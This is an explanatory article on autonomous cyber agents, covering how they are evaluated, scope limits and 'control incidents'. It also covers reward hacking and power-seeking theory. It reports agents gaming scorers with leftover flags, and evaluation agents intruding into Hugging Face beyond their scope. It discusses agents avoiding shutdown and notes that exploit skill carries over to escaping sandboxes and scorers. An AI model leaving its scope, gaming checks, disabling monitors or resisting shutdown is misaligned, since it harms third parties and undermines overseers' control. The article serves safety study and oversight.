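# Autonomous cyber agents and emergent behaviour: how goal-pursuing tools exceed their designers' intended methods

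## What an autonomous cyber agent is and what limits it is given

An autonomous cyber agent is a language model given tools and a security goal, which plans and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models are the best-known examples. Security teams use cyber agents to find weaknesses in software and networks before criminals do, and AI developers use them to test how much damage a new model could do. In both uses, people set the goal and leave most of the method to the agent. This makes agents useful, but it also means that an agent may reach its goal by a method its designers did not intend, or through systems it had no permission to touch. Such behaviour is called "emergent" when nobody programmed it or asked for it.

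A language model on its own only produces text. Early systems such as PentestGPT could reason about an attack, but a human operator had to type in the commands and report the results back (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*). Models went from advising to acting when developers added a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades the resulting systems by how much they may do without human approval. Level 0 systems only make recommendations, while Level 3 systems, which include autonomous cyber agents, plan and execute a whole task with little or no human intervention. The levels describe how much authority people have given a system, not how skilled it is, so the same model can be used in a Level 1 assistant and a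 Level 3 agent.

### The working loop

Most tests of cyber ability are based on capture-the-flag contests. The organisers hide a secret string, called a flag, in a target system, and submitting it counts as proof that the contestant broke in. In a very easy hypothetical test, the target is a practice website for an imaginary library, the flag is in the chief librarian's borrowing record, and the agent has an ordinary reader's account.

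The harness starts the run by giving the model its goal, its account details and a description of its tools. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and decides to search the site for pages that the builders forgot to remove. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, which shows that no such pages exist, so the model revises its plan. The reader's own record has a number, so the agent requests a record with a different number. The site should check who is making the request but doesn't, and it returns the librarian's record, which contains the flag. The agent submits the flag. The scorer, the automatic procedure that decides whether an agent has succeeded, compares it with the stored copy and marks a pass.

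The request that fetched the librarian's record was an exploit, which is an input or sequence of actions that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit. Harder tasks need many exploits and many more repetitions of the same cycle. Shahriar and colleagues divide the cycle more finely into eight stages, from parsing the task to the agent checking its own output, though simpler agents skip some of them.

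Evaluators run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. They also give it a token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write before the run ends. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this cap understates what the models can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate its measure of progress.

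The library's scorer checks only the string, so an agent that came across the flag in the organisers' notes would also pass. Some tests therefore add a second check. ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to succeed the agent must retrieve the flag by running its own code on the target, and a second AI system must confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw.

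### Authorisation, scope and rules of engagement

In most countries, it would be a crime to do to a real library what the agent did to the imaginary one. A human professional may do it because the owner has agreed. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) defines penetration testing as systematic, authorised, offensive security testing. Before starting, the tester gets written permission from someone entitled to give it. The agreement sets the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the client has authorised, often down to individual network addresses. It also sets rules of engagement: the hours of work, the methods the client rules out (such as crashing a live service or deceiving staff), whom to call if something breaks, and what to do with any personal data the tester finds. If the tester finds a password that would also open a supplier's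 server, the supplier is still out of scope, so the tester stops and asks.

An agent receives the same limits through its instructions, its permissions and the network around it. The instructions state the goal and, if the operator included them, the scope and the rules. Permissions determine which accounts, files and tools the harness makes available. Network barriers determine which machines the agent can reach, and the strictest block every address that isn't on an approved list. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (the US standards institute, signals-intelligence agency and civilian cyber-defence agency), recommends all of these together.

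An instruction works only if the model interprets it as the operator meant and follows it, whereas a permission or a network barrier works regardless of what the model concludes, provided that people configured it correctly. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in AISI's most difficult test to date, a set-up error gave the agents more access to internal machines than the researchers had intended. If a barrier allows something the operator never authorised, the only remaining limit is the instruction, if anybody wrote one. Much of the trouble with these agents arises when they can reach a system that they are not authorised to attack.

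Safeguards built for chatbots are less helpful for autonomous cyber agents. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath argue that these safeguards assume a supervising human, a single exchange, trustworthy input and text-only output. A penetration-testing agent runs long campaigns on its own, takes in material from the systems it is attacking, and turns its output directly into commands. The mismatch is easy to see, though they argue from how the systems are built and have no experiment to support the argument.

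### Why developers test with some safeguards off

Commercial models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and they come with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and responses and can block them. Both interfere with measurement, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. On one multiple-choice biology test, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% when every refusal was counted as a correct answer. The second figure is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but a gap of 27 points leaves too much uncertainty for anyone deciding whether a model is dangerous.

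For cyber tests, evaluators usually disable the refusals and classifiers that would block an attack, but keep the sandbox in place. This lets them measure what the model could do for someone who had found a way round the safeguards, which they could not learn from the public version's scores.

An agent under test works with fewer restraints than the product the public uses, so limiting what it does depends more on its instructions and the sandbox. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states the company's belief, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face by agents running a cyber evaluation. The company is judging its own safeguards, but if it is right, the reduced restraints in the test were part of the cause.

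### What the agents could do by late 2026

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, but real intrusions chain many steps together. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find an attack path, a series of steps, each enabled by the one before, that leads from its starting access to its goal. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The agent must extract data from a protected internal database, and the scorer gives partial credit at nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed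 an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. The range had no defenders, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms.

In September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's rules, a model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a high-level goal. Part of the evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety and validation but could not give it ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, then needed 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release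 because the first version turned out to lack some of the usual defences.

Outside testing supports the size of the advance more clearly than it supports the label. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty class.

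The newest result is from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), which describes a range with much stronger security controls and no planted route to compromise.

| Date (2026) | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
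| May | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

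The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair for the models' skill, since a larger budget, a better harness or a human guide could all raise the scores. But the models could do worse against a real organisation. The range had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the set-up error had already put the agents inside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also cautions that the results do not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

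### Four cases that are easy to confuse

An agent this skilled will often do things its operator did not foresee, and only some of them are failures. The imaginary library helps distinguish the failures from the rest.

If the agent ignores the record numbers and finds a flaw in the website that the organisers didn't know about, its method is surprising but within scope. Clients pay penetration testers to find such flaws, and an autonomous agent is useful largely because it can find methods its operator didn't expect. Any success in Zero Energy had to come from an unplanned method, because AISI had planted no route to find. According to He and colleagues, some agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, also discover attack strategies that nobody had documented.

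Now suppose that the organisers have left a copy of the flag in a file on the agent's own machine, and the agent submits that. The agent passes, but the website's security has not been tested. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated goal in a way its author did not intend, and theorists have described it formally. It is usually called reward hacking when the agent's target is a training reward or an evaluation score. Specification gaming can be hard to distinguish from a welcome surprise. In one exploit-writing test, GPT-6 Astra was given a known flaw, failed to build a working exploit from it, and reached the goal with a different published flaw that it recalled. A client who had hired a tester might be delighted with that result. OpenAI wanted to measure skill at developing exploits, so it took the episode as a sign that exposure to old flaws in training had inflated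 the score. Whether an action counts as resourceful or as gaming depends on the purpose of the task, which the person who set it may never have written down.

An agent leaves its scope when it breaks into a system it has no permission to use, such as the organisers' own server or a stranger's, even if the technique is ordinary. It may also be gaming the task, for instance by stealing the flag from that server. But an agent that solves the task as intended is still intruding if it uses someone else's computer without permission along the way.

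In the remaining case, a person directs the agent at a real library. This is misuse, because the agent follows its instructions and the wrongdoing is the person's. The defences against misuse differ from those against an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI plans for the two separately. It relies on refusals, classifiers and restricted access to counter malicious users. To counter unauthorised actions by the model itself, it trains the model to respect restrictions and uses monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a run.

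### The official definition of a control incident

Incident reporting had no settled term for an agent that breaks its limits unprompted until October 2026, when joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA introduced "control incident". The agencies define this as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. They use "super intelligence agents" for highly capable AI agents in general. A control incident can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. An event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one is a near-miss.

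"Uninstructed" excludes any action directed by the operator, including misuse, or by an adversary. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker planted in a web page (a prompt injection), or responds to a trigger that someone deliberately hid in the model (a backdoor), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. An operator cannot dismiss an event because a human error in the set-up made it possible, since the agencies' examples of what a control incident could involve include an agent exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration that people introduced by mistake.

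A control incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in that it is defined by its source, the AI system, rather than by its target, a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being asked to. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments causes a control incident without attacking any computer.

Two words in the definition are open to dispute. "Implicit" means that an agent can break a rule the operator never wrote down. This is sensible, since nobody can list every forbidden act, but investigators must then reconstruct what the operator took for granted. "Uninstructed" is harder to apply when the operator supplies a goal and no method, because every step the agent takes then serves an instruction in some sense. The definition works only if giving an agent a goal does not count as instructing each action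 it takes to reach it. On that reading, a surprising exploit against an authorised target is not an incident, because it compromises no limit on the task. An intrusion into a stranger's server is an incident if it is significant, even when the agent was pursuing the goal it was given. Specification gaming may or may not qualify. Submitting a flag from a leftover file may spoil a test without breaching any limit, while disabling a monitor to get at the same file would compromise human oversight.

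## Theory: why a stated goal leaves the method open

A goal defines which outcomes count as success but leaves the method almost entirely open. The agent attacking the imaginary library could get its flag by requesting the record by number, guessing the librarian's password, breaking into the company that hosts the website, or copying the organisers' notes. The operator would welcome the first method, might accept the second and would object to the other two, but all four meet the goal. The operator has to distinguish them through scope, rules and permissions, and can do that only for methods that somebody has thought of.

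### Side effects and unwritten rules

Researchers described this problem well before language models could act on their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. The designers can deduct points for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. A reward that depends on one feature of the world gives every other feature a weight of zero, so an agent maximising it may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect. In a capture-the-flag task, a reward that covers only the flag likewise gives an agent no reason to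 avoid damaging a stranger's server.

One proposed remedy is to penalise influence as well as damage, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to use the water there. This is hard to apply to a penetration-testing agent, whose job is to get into positions from which it could do harm.

A human worker would walk around the vase without being told. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why by comparing reward design to writing contracts. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, which real contracts almost never do. An agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but neither party means it to require payment for rotten peas. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot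 foresee every circumstance, thinking and drafting cost money, courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter, and the parties may prefer to settle some points later.

Most of these reasons carry over to AI. A designer overlooks possible side effects, runs out of engineering time, cannot turn some of what matters into a reward that a system can learn from, or plans to correct the reward after seeing what happens. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. The library's organisers face the same problem, because they can check a string quickly, but to learn how the agent obtained it they would have to read the whole transcript of the agent's run.

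Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them in. The worker's contract implicitly forbids breaking vases, and someone who breaks one may have to pay for it, lose the job, earn a bad reputation or feel ashamed. A human penetration tester who finds a supplier's password faces similar consequences for using it, and could also be prosecuted. The robot in the example faces none of these, since its reward depends only on boxes.

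Language models complicate the comparison because they have learned from text in which people discuss law, manners and professional duty. A model can therefore often work out the implied term that the 2018 robot had no means of finding. But a model that can state a rule may still break it when following it would prevent the model from reaching its goal, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

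Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on an economic result about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. In a cyber task, it is easy to measure whether an agent captured the flag but hard to measure whether it stayed within scope. Raising the reward for flags without improving the checks on scope therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to go out of scope.

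### The price of leaving scope

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty must be to replace the missing implied terms. Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the probability of success multiplied by the value of success, minus a deduction for time and computing. Success is worth 1 and giving up is worth 0. The intended exploit works with probability 0.30 and has a deduction of 0.05, so its expected value is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A route through an out-of-scope server works with probability 0.50 and has a deduction of 0.10, so its expected value is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. With no penalty, the agent takes the out-of-scope route, even though the deduction is twice as large.

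Now suppose the operator imposes a penalty, P, for leaving scope, and a monitor catches violations with probability 0.2. The agent incurs the penalty only when caught, so the expected penalty is 0.2P and the value of the out-of-scope route falls from 0.40 to 0.40 − 0.2P. This equals the intended route's value of 0.25 when P is 0.75, and any larger penalty deters the violation. The break-even penalty is five times the out-of-scope route's original advantage of 0.15 because the monitor catches only one violation in five.

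Suppose next that the intended method cannot work, perhaps because somebody has repaired the flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit. Trying the intended exploit now loses 0.05 and never succeeds, so its value is −0.05, and giving up, with a value of 0, is better. The agent's best alternative to the out-of-scope route is therefore worth 0 instead of 0.25, and the penalty P must be 2 to bring the value of that route, 0.40 − 0.2P, down to 0.

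| Option | No penalty | Penalty 0.75 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended exploit, task possible | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intended exploit, task impossible | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Out-of-scope route | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Giving up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The out-of-scope route is no better than before, so the required penalty rises only because the legitimate route has become worse. An operator who chose a penalty of 1 after testing the agent on solvable tasks would see no violations in testing, but would see one on the first broken task. The operator may not know that the task is broken, and an agent that wrongly concludes that a hard task is impossible faces the same choice. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face also involved impossible tasks.

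Other changes can replace a larger penalty. If the monitor caught 80% of violations, the two thresholds would fall from 0.75 and 2 to about 0.19 and 0.5. The operator could also give the agent credit of 0.20 for stopping and reporting that it is stuck. The threshold on an impossible task would then be 1 instead of 2, because the violation would have to be worth more than 0.20 to the agent. However, the agent would also abandon any task it thought had less than a 25% chance of success. A network barrier that holds is simpler, because it reduces the out-of-scope route's chance of success to zero without any penalty.

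The numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on the assumption that an agent keeps the value of its success even when the monitor catches it. If detection cancelled the success, the thresholds would be 0.25 and 1.5. More importantly, a language model may not compare expected values. The calculation describes what the incentives favour, but not how closely a given model follows them.

### Reward hacking and its formal definition

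A penalty is an attempt to repair a faulty reward, which raises the question of how good a reward must be before it is safe to maximise. Amodei and colleagues collected ways that rewards fail. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. The use of cleaning products normally tracks how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using them could pour bleach down the drain. This second failure is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure stops being good when people make it a target.

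A third kind of failure is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with the device that computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a software flaw in the reward is, for the agent, part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other. This bears directly on cyber agents because a capture-the-flag scorer is a program on a computer, and the agent is skilled at breaking into computers.

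Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. It uses the term "policy", meaning a rule that fixes how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. A reward function gives every policy an expected total reward, written J. The true reward measures what the designer cares about, and the proxy reward is the stand-in that the agent receives. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

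J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

Moving from A to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If this is not true of any two policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable. In the library, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for any correct flag, and the true reward is 1 only for a flag obtained through a flaw in the website. An agent that attacks the website and succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.3 on both. An agent that copies the flag from a leftover file gets 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

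Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Any gain on the proxy is then worth at least one room, and leaving the kitchen uncleaned can cancel that gain but not outweigh it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

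The first proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy value (0.6 against 0.5) but the lower true value (0.6 against 1.5). The policies' proxy values can now be as close as we like, so the value of cleaning the kitchen can outweigh the difference.

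Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same value and so cannot guide behaviour. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by how often the policy leads to it. If a policy gives every action some chance, a small adjustment can shift those frequencies in any direction that the environment permits. If the two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, some small adjustment raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

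The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. It assumes nothing about how actions change the world. The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to those that are nearly free of randomness. Useful unhackable proxies are certain to exist only if the designer limits the agent to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently. The theorem still applies to an agent behind a network barrier, since the agent can vary its behaviour continuously there, but the barrier may remove the policies that do the most harm.

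The result proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats a tiny misranking the same as a disastrous one. It also counts cases where a policy has a low proxy reward but an excellent true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, even though training would be very unlikely to reach such a policy. Real training passes through a narrow sequence of policies. A language model starts from habits learned from human text, and the theorem does not address where those habits lead.

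Only experiments can show how often reward hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others in which maximising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some earlier experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what an operator would want to know. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It ignores harmless misrankings, but it can also miss behaviour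 that matters. If training made a cyber agent much better at finding real flaws, but the agent also stole an occasional flag, its total true reward could still be above the base policy's, in which case the theft would not count as reward hacking.

### Why access, information and continued operation are so widely useful

These definitions establish whether a reward can lead an agent astray but not in which direction. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 proposed a partial answer. Bostrom's version, called instrumental convergence, holds that a few intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers who took up the idea have mostly discussed the aims of acquiring resources and resisting deactivation.

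The library example shows that an agent can have reason to seek access, information and survival without valuing them for their own sake, because they help with many different goals. An administrator's password opens the chief librarian's record, and it would have opened any other record the organisers might have chosen. A map of the network is useful both to an agent stealing data and to one repairing the servers. Whatever the goal, the run has to last long enough for the agent to reach it.

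*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains instrumental convergence as the claim that power is useful for pursuing objectives, whatever kind of system pursues them. Some critics, among them Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, have seen worries about power-seeking AI as anthropomorphism. They argue that people seek power because evolution rewarded it, and that machines have no such history. That is a good reply to anyone who argues from human nature, but instrumental convergence does not depend on human nature.

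### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the argument. They define the power of a situation as the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and excluding the reward for the starting situation itself. Suppose each possible final state has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one final state can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose between two takes the better one and can expect 2/3, and with three it can expect 3/4. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads, on average, to situations with more power than other actions would.

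The central theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose that relabelling the states turns one group of long-run outcomes into part of a larger group, and that the two groups do not overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes. Then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger group. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Staying on leaves more long-run outcomes available, so optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down.

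"Most" has a special meaning here, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and survival is best in four. The theorem generalises this count to any reward function. Among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour the larger group as favour the smaller.

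The count gives every arrangement equal weight, but designers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even a careful designer may find it hard to specify a goal that creates no bad incentive to seek power. But an agent that earns its reward by submitting a flag and ending the run has no reason to keep running afterwards. The theorem also assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, whereas an intruder sees only a small part of a computer network.

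An action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The first keeps more options open on average, but it is optimal for a randomly drawn goal with probability only 1/3.

### Whether trained networks maximise reward

The most criticized assumption is that the agent behaves optimally for its reward function. Turner himself disputed the idea that trained agents pursue reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning produces a network with habits, and perhaps goals, that past rewards have shaped, and this network need not pursue reward in new situations. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A cyber agent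 would qualify if it reliably preferred getting a pass mark without breaking in to breaking in without getting a pass mark.

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to one family of training methods, model-free policy gradients, which includes a method developers have often used on language models. The dispute is not settled. According to the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds the opposite view for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

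If the objection is right, a theorem about optimal agents does not directly predict what a trained network will do. Turner and Tadepalli reply that the agent need not be optimal, and that a weaker property they call retargetability is enough. In their argument, a process turns a setting, such as a reward function, into behaviour. If each setting that leads the agent to shut down can be rearranged into, say, four different settings that lead it to keep going, and no two shutdown settings share a rearrangement, then at least four times as many settings lead to continued operation as to shutdown. The argument holds for perfect maximisers, some simple learning algorithms and even an agent that picks an outcome at random.

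This applies only to training methods that are good enough. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could have directed it to a goal outside. Algorithms that explore better can be directed to distant goals, and Turner and Tadepalli expect that flexibility to bring stronger tendencies to seek power. In 2022 they judged it safe to train an agent on a task because no agent could learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay running against its designers' wishes. This reason is weaker now that agents complete 32-step attacks on simulated networks.

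For real networks, the reply still depends on the assumption that changing the reward changes what the trained agent ends up pursuing, which Turner and Tadepalli label speculation. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this gap more directly. They assume that the agent has learned one of the many goals that would have earned the same rewards in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid doing so, it will probably avoid shutdown. A critic can accept the proof but deny that a trained network has learned a goal in the required sense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give the general thesis only limited support, but that such results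 should predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

A more practical objection is that developers can train against power-seeking. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers the possibility that this may not be very hard for people who are trying to do it, since evolution never tried. The objection has some merit for shutdown, because a cyber agent loses little of its usefulness by stopping when told to. It is weaker for access, because a cyber agent's goal is known, and we can see that access helps with it without averaging over possible goals. Capture-the-flag training also rewards the agent for gaining access, so developers cannot train that tendency away without losing the skill they wanted. They have to teach the agent to seek access only inside its scope, even when the only route to the flag lies outside it.

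## Theory: how separate weaknesses combine into unforeseen methods

An agent with a reason to leave its scope still needs a way to do it, and most computer systems offer more ways than their designers know of. Two bodies of theory explain why. Research on exploits describes how a single program can do things nobody designed it to do, and research on attack graphs describes how several small weaknesses can add up to a serious intrusion.

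### Exploits as programs

A library website is meant to do a few things, such as show a reader her own record and reject wrong passwords, but the computer that runs it can do far more. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) argues that a successful exploit always proves that somebody held a false belief about what a system could compute. It gives the example of the Good Times hoax, which warned people that reading a certain email would harm their computers. Experts laughed because email was plain text, and text could not take over a machine. A few years later, mail programs began to run code contained in messages, so reading an email could then harm a computer.

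Bratus and colleagues call the unexpected computer inside a system a "weird machine". Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk, and Dullien's 2017 paper, *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, defines it formally. Dullien starts from an intended machine, made up of all the states the program should be in and the rules by which each input moves it between them. The programmer writes software to imitate this machine on a real computer, whose memory can hold vastly more arrangements of data than the intended machine has states. Some arrangements represent intended states, and some occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls all the others weird states. A programming mistake or a hardware fault can let an attacker push the computer into one.

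The program may keep running in a weird state, applying its usual rules to data the programmer never planned for. Each further input then changes the memory in an unplanned way, so the attacker's inputs act as instructions. An exploit is a sequence of these inputs that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

In the library example from the start, the missing check creates a state that the intended website does not have, in which it is about to send the librarian's record to an ordinary reader. A single request is enough to exploit it. Most weird machines are much harder to use. Nobody designed their instructions, so an attacker has to study and experiment to learn what each input does, and Dullien (2011) noted in an earlier talk that most of these instructions simply crash the program. Even specialists misjudge what is possible, and Dullien lists several flaws that much of the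 security community considered useless to an attacker until somebody exploited them.

Dullien tries out his definitions on a tiny imaginary server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password, and releases a secret to anyone who sends its password. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, and an attacker should do no better than guessing. Dullien then gives the attacker the unrealistic power to change one bit of memory, at any moment and almost anywhere.

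Dullien compares two versions of a server that do the same job. One keeps the secrets in a plain table and searches it from start to finish. He proves that being able to change one bit gives an attacker almost no advantage in this version, since an attacker without that ability could achieve the same with at most 10,000 more messages. The other version is faster because each entry stores the address of the next, but changing one bit there is enough to extract someone else's secret. Both versions meet the same specification, so nobody could tell from it which one was safe.

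### The test environment is also software

To write an exploit, an agent has to find out what a program will actually do, regardless of what it is for. Skill at writing exploits is therefore skill at finding unintended methods, and the techniques are much the same whether the program belongs to the target or to the people running the test. The sandbox, the harness and the scorer are all software with weird states of their own, so an agent that gets better at exploiting the practice library also gets better, other things being equal, at escaping the test. Whether it tries to escape depends on its incentives and habits.

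Evaluators also have to judge the environment as a whole. Bratus and colleagues point out that a secure server can hardly be trusted if it relies on faulty components to process its input, and that exploits often arise from how components interact. Likewise, a well-built sandbox gives little protection if the agent can use a faulty service that connects to the outside.

Dullien is sceptical of defences that block one particular method, as evaluators might do after catching an agent using an unintended one. He compares them to banning one idiom from a programming language, because the attacker has to work out an alternative only once and can then reuse it. He prefers defences that detect large classes of corrupted states and stop the program at once. His proof about the plain-table server also suggests that developers should keep barriers and scorers simple enough to verify, although it covers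 only a toy computer and an attacker who can change a single bit.

### How harmless weaknesses form an attack

*A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, by Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, describes an attack path as the typical way into a network and defines an attack graph as the set of all possible attack paths. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, sometimes across a whole wall. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues showed how to generate them automatically. Longstaff and Wing reprinted that paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004).

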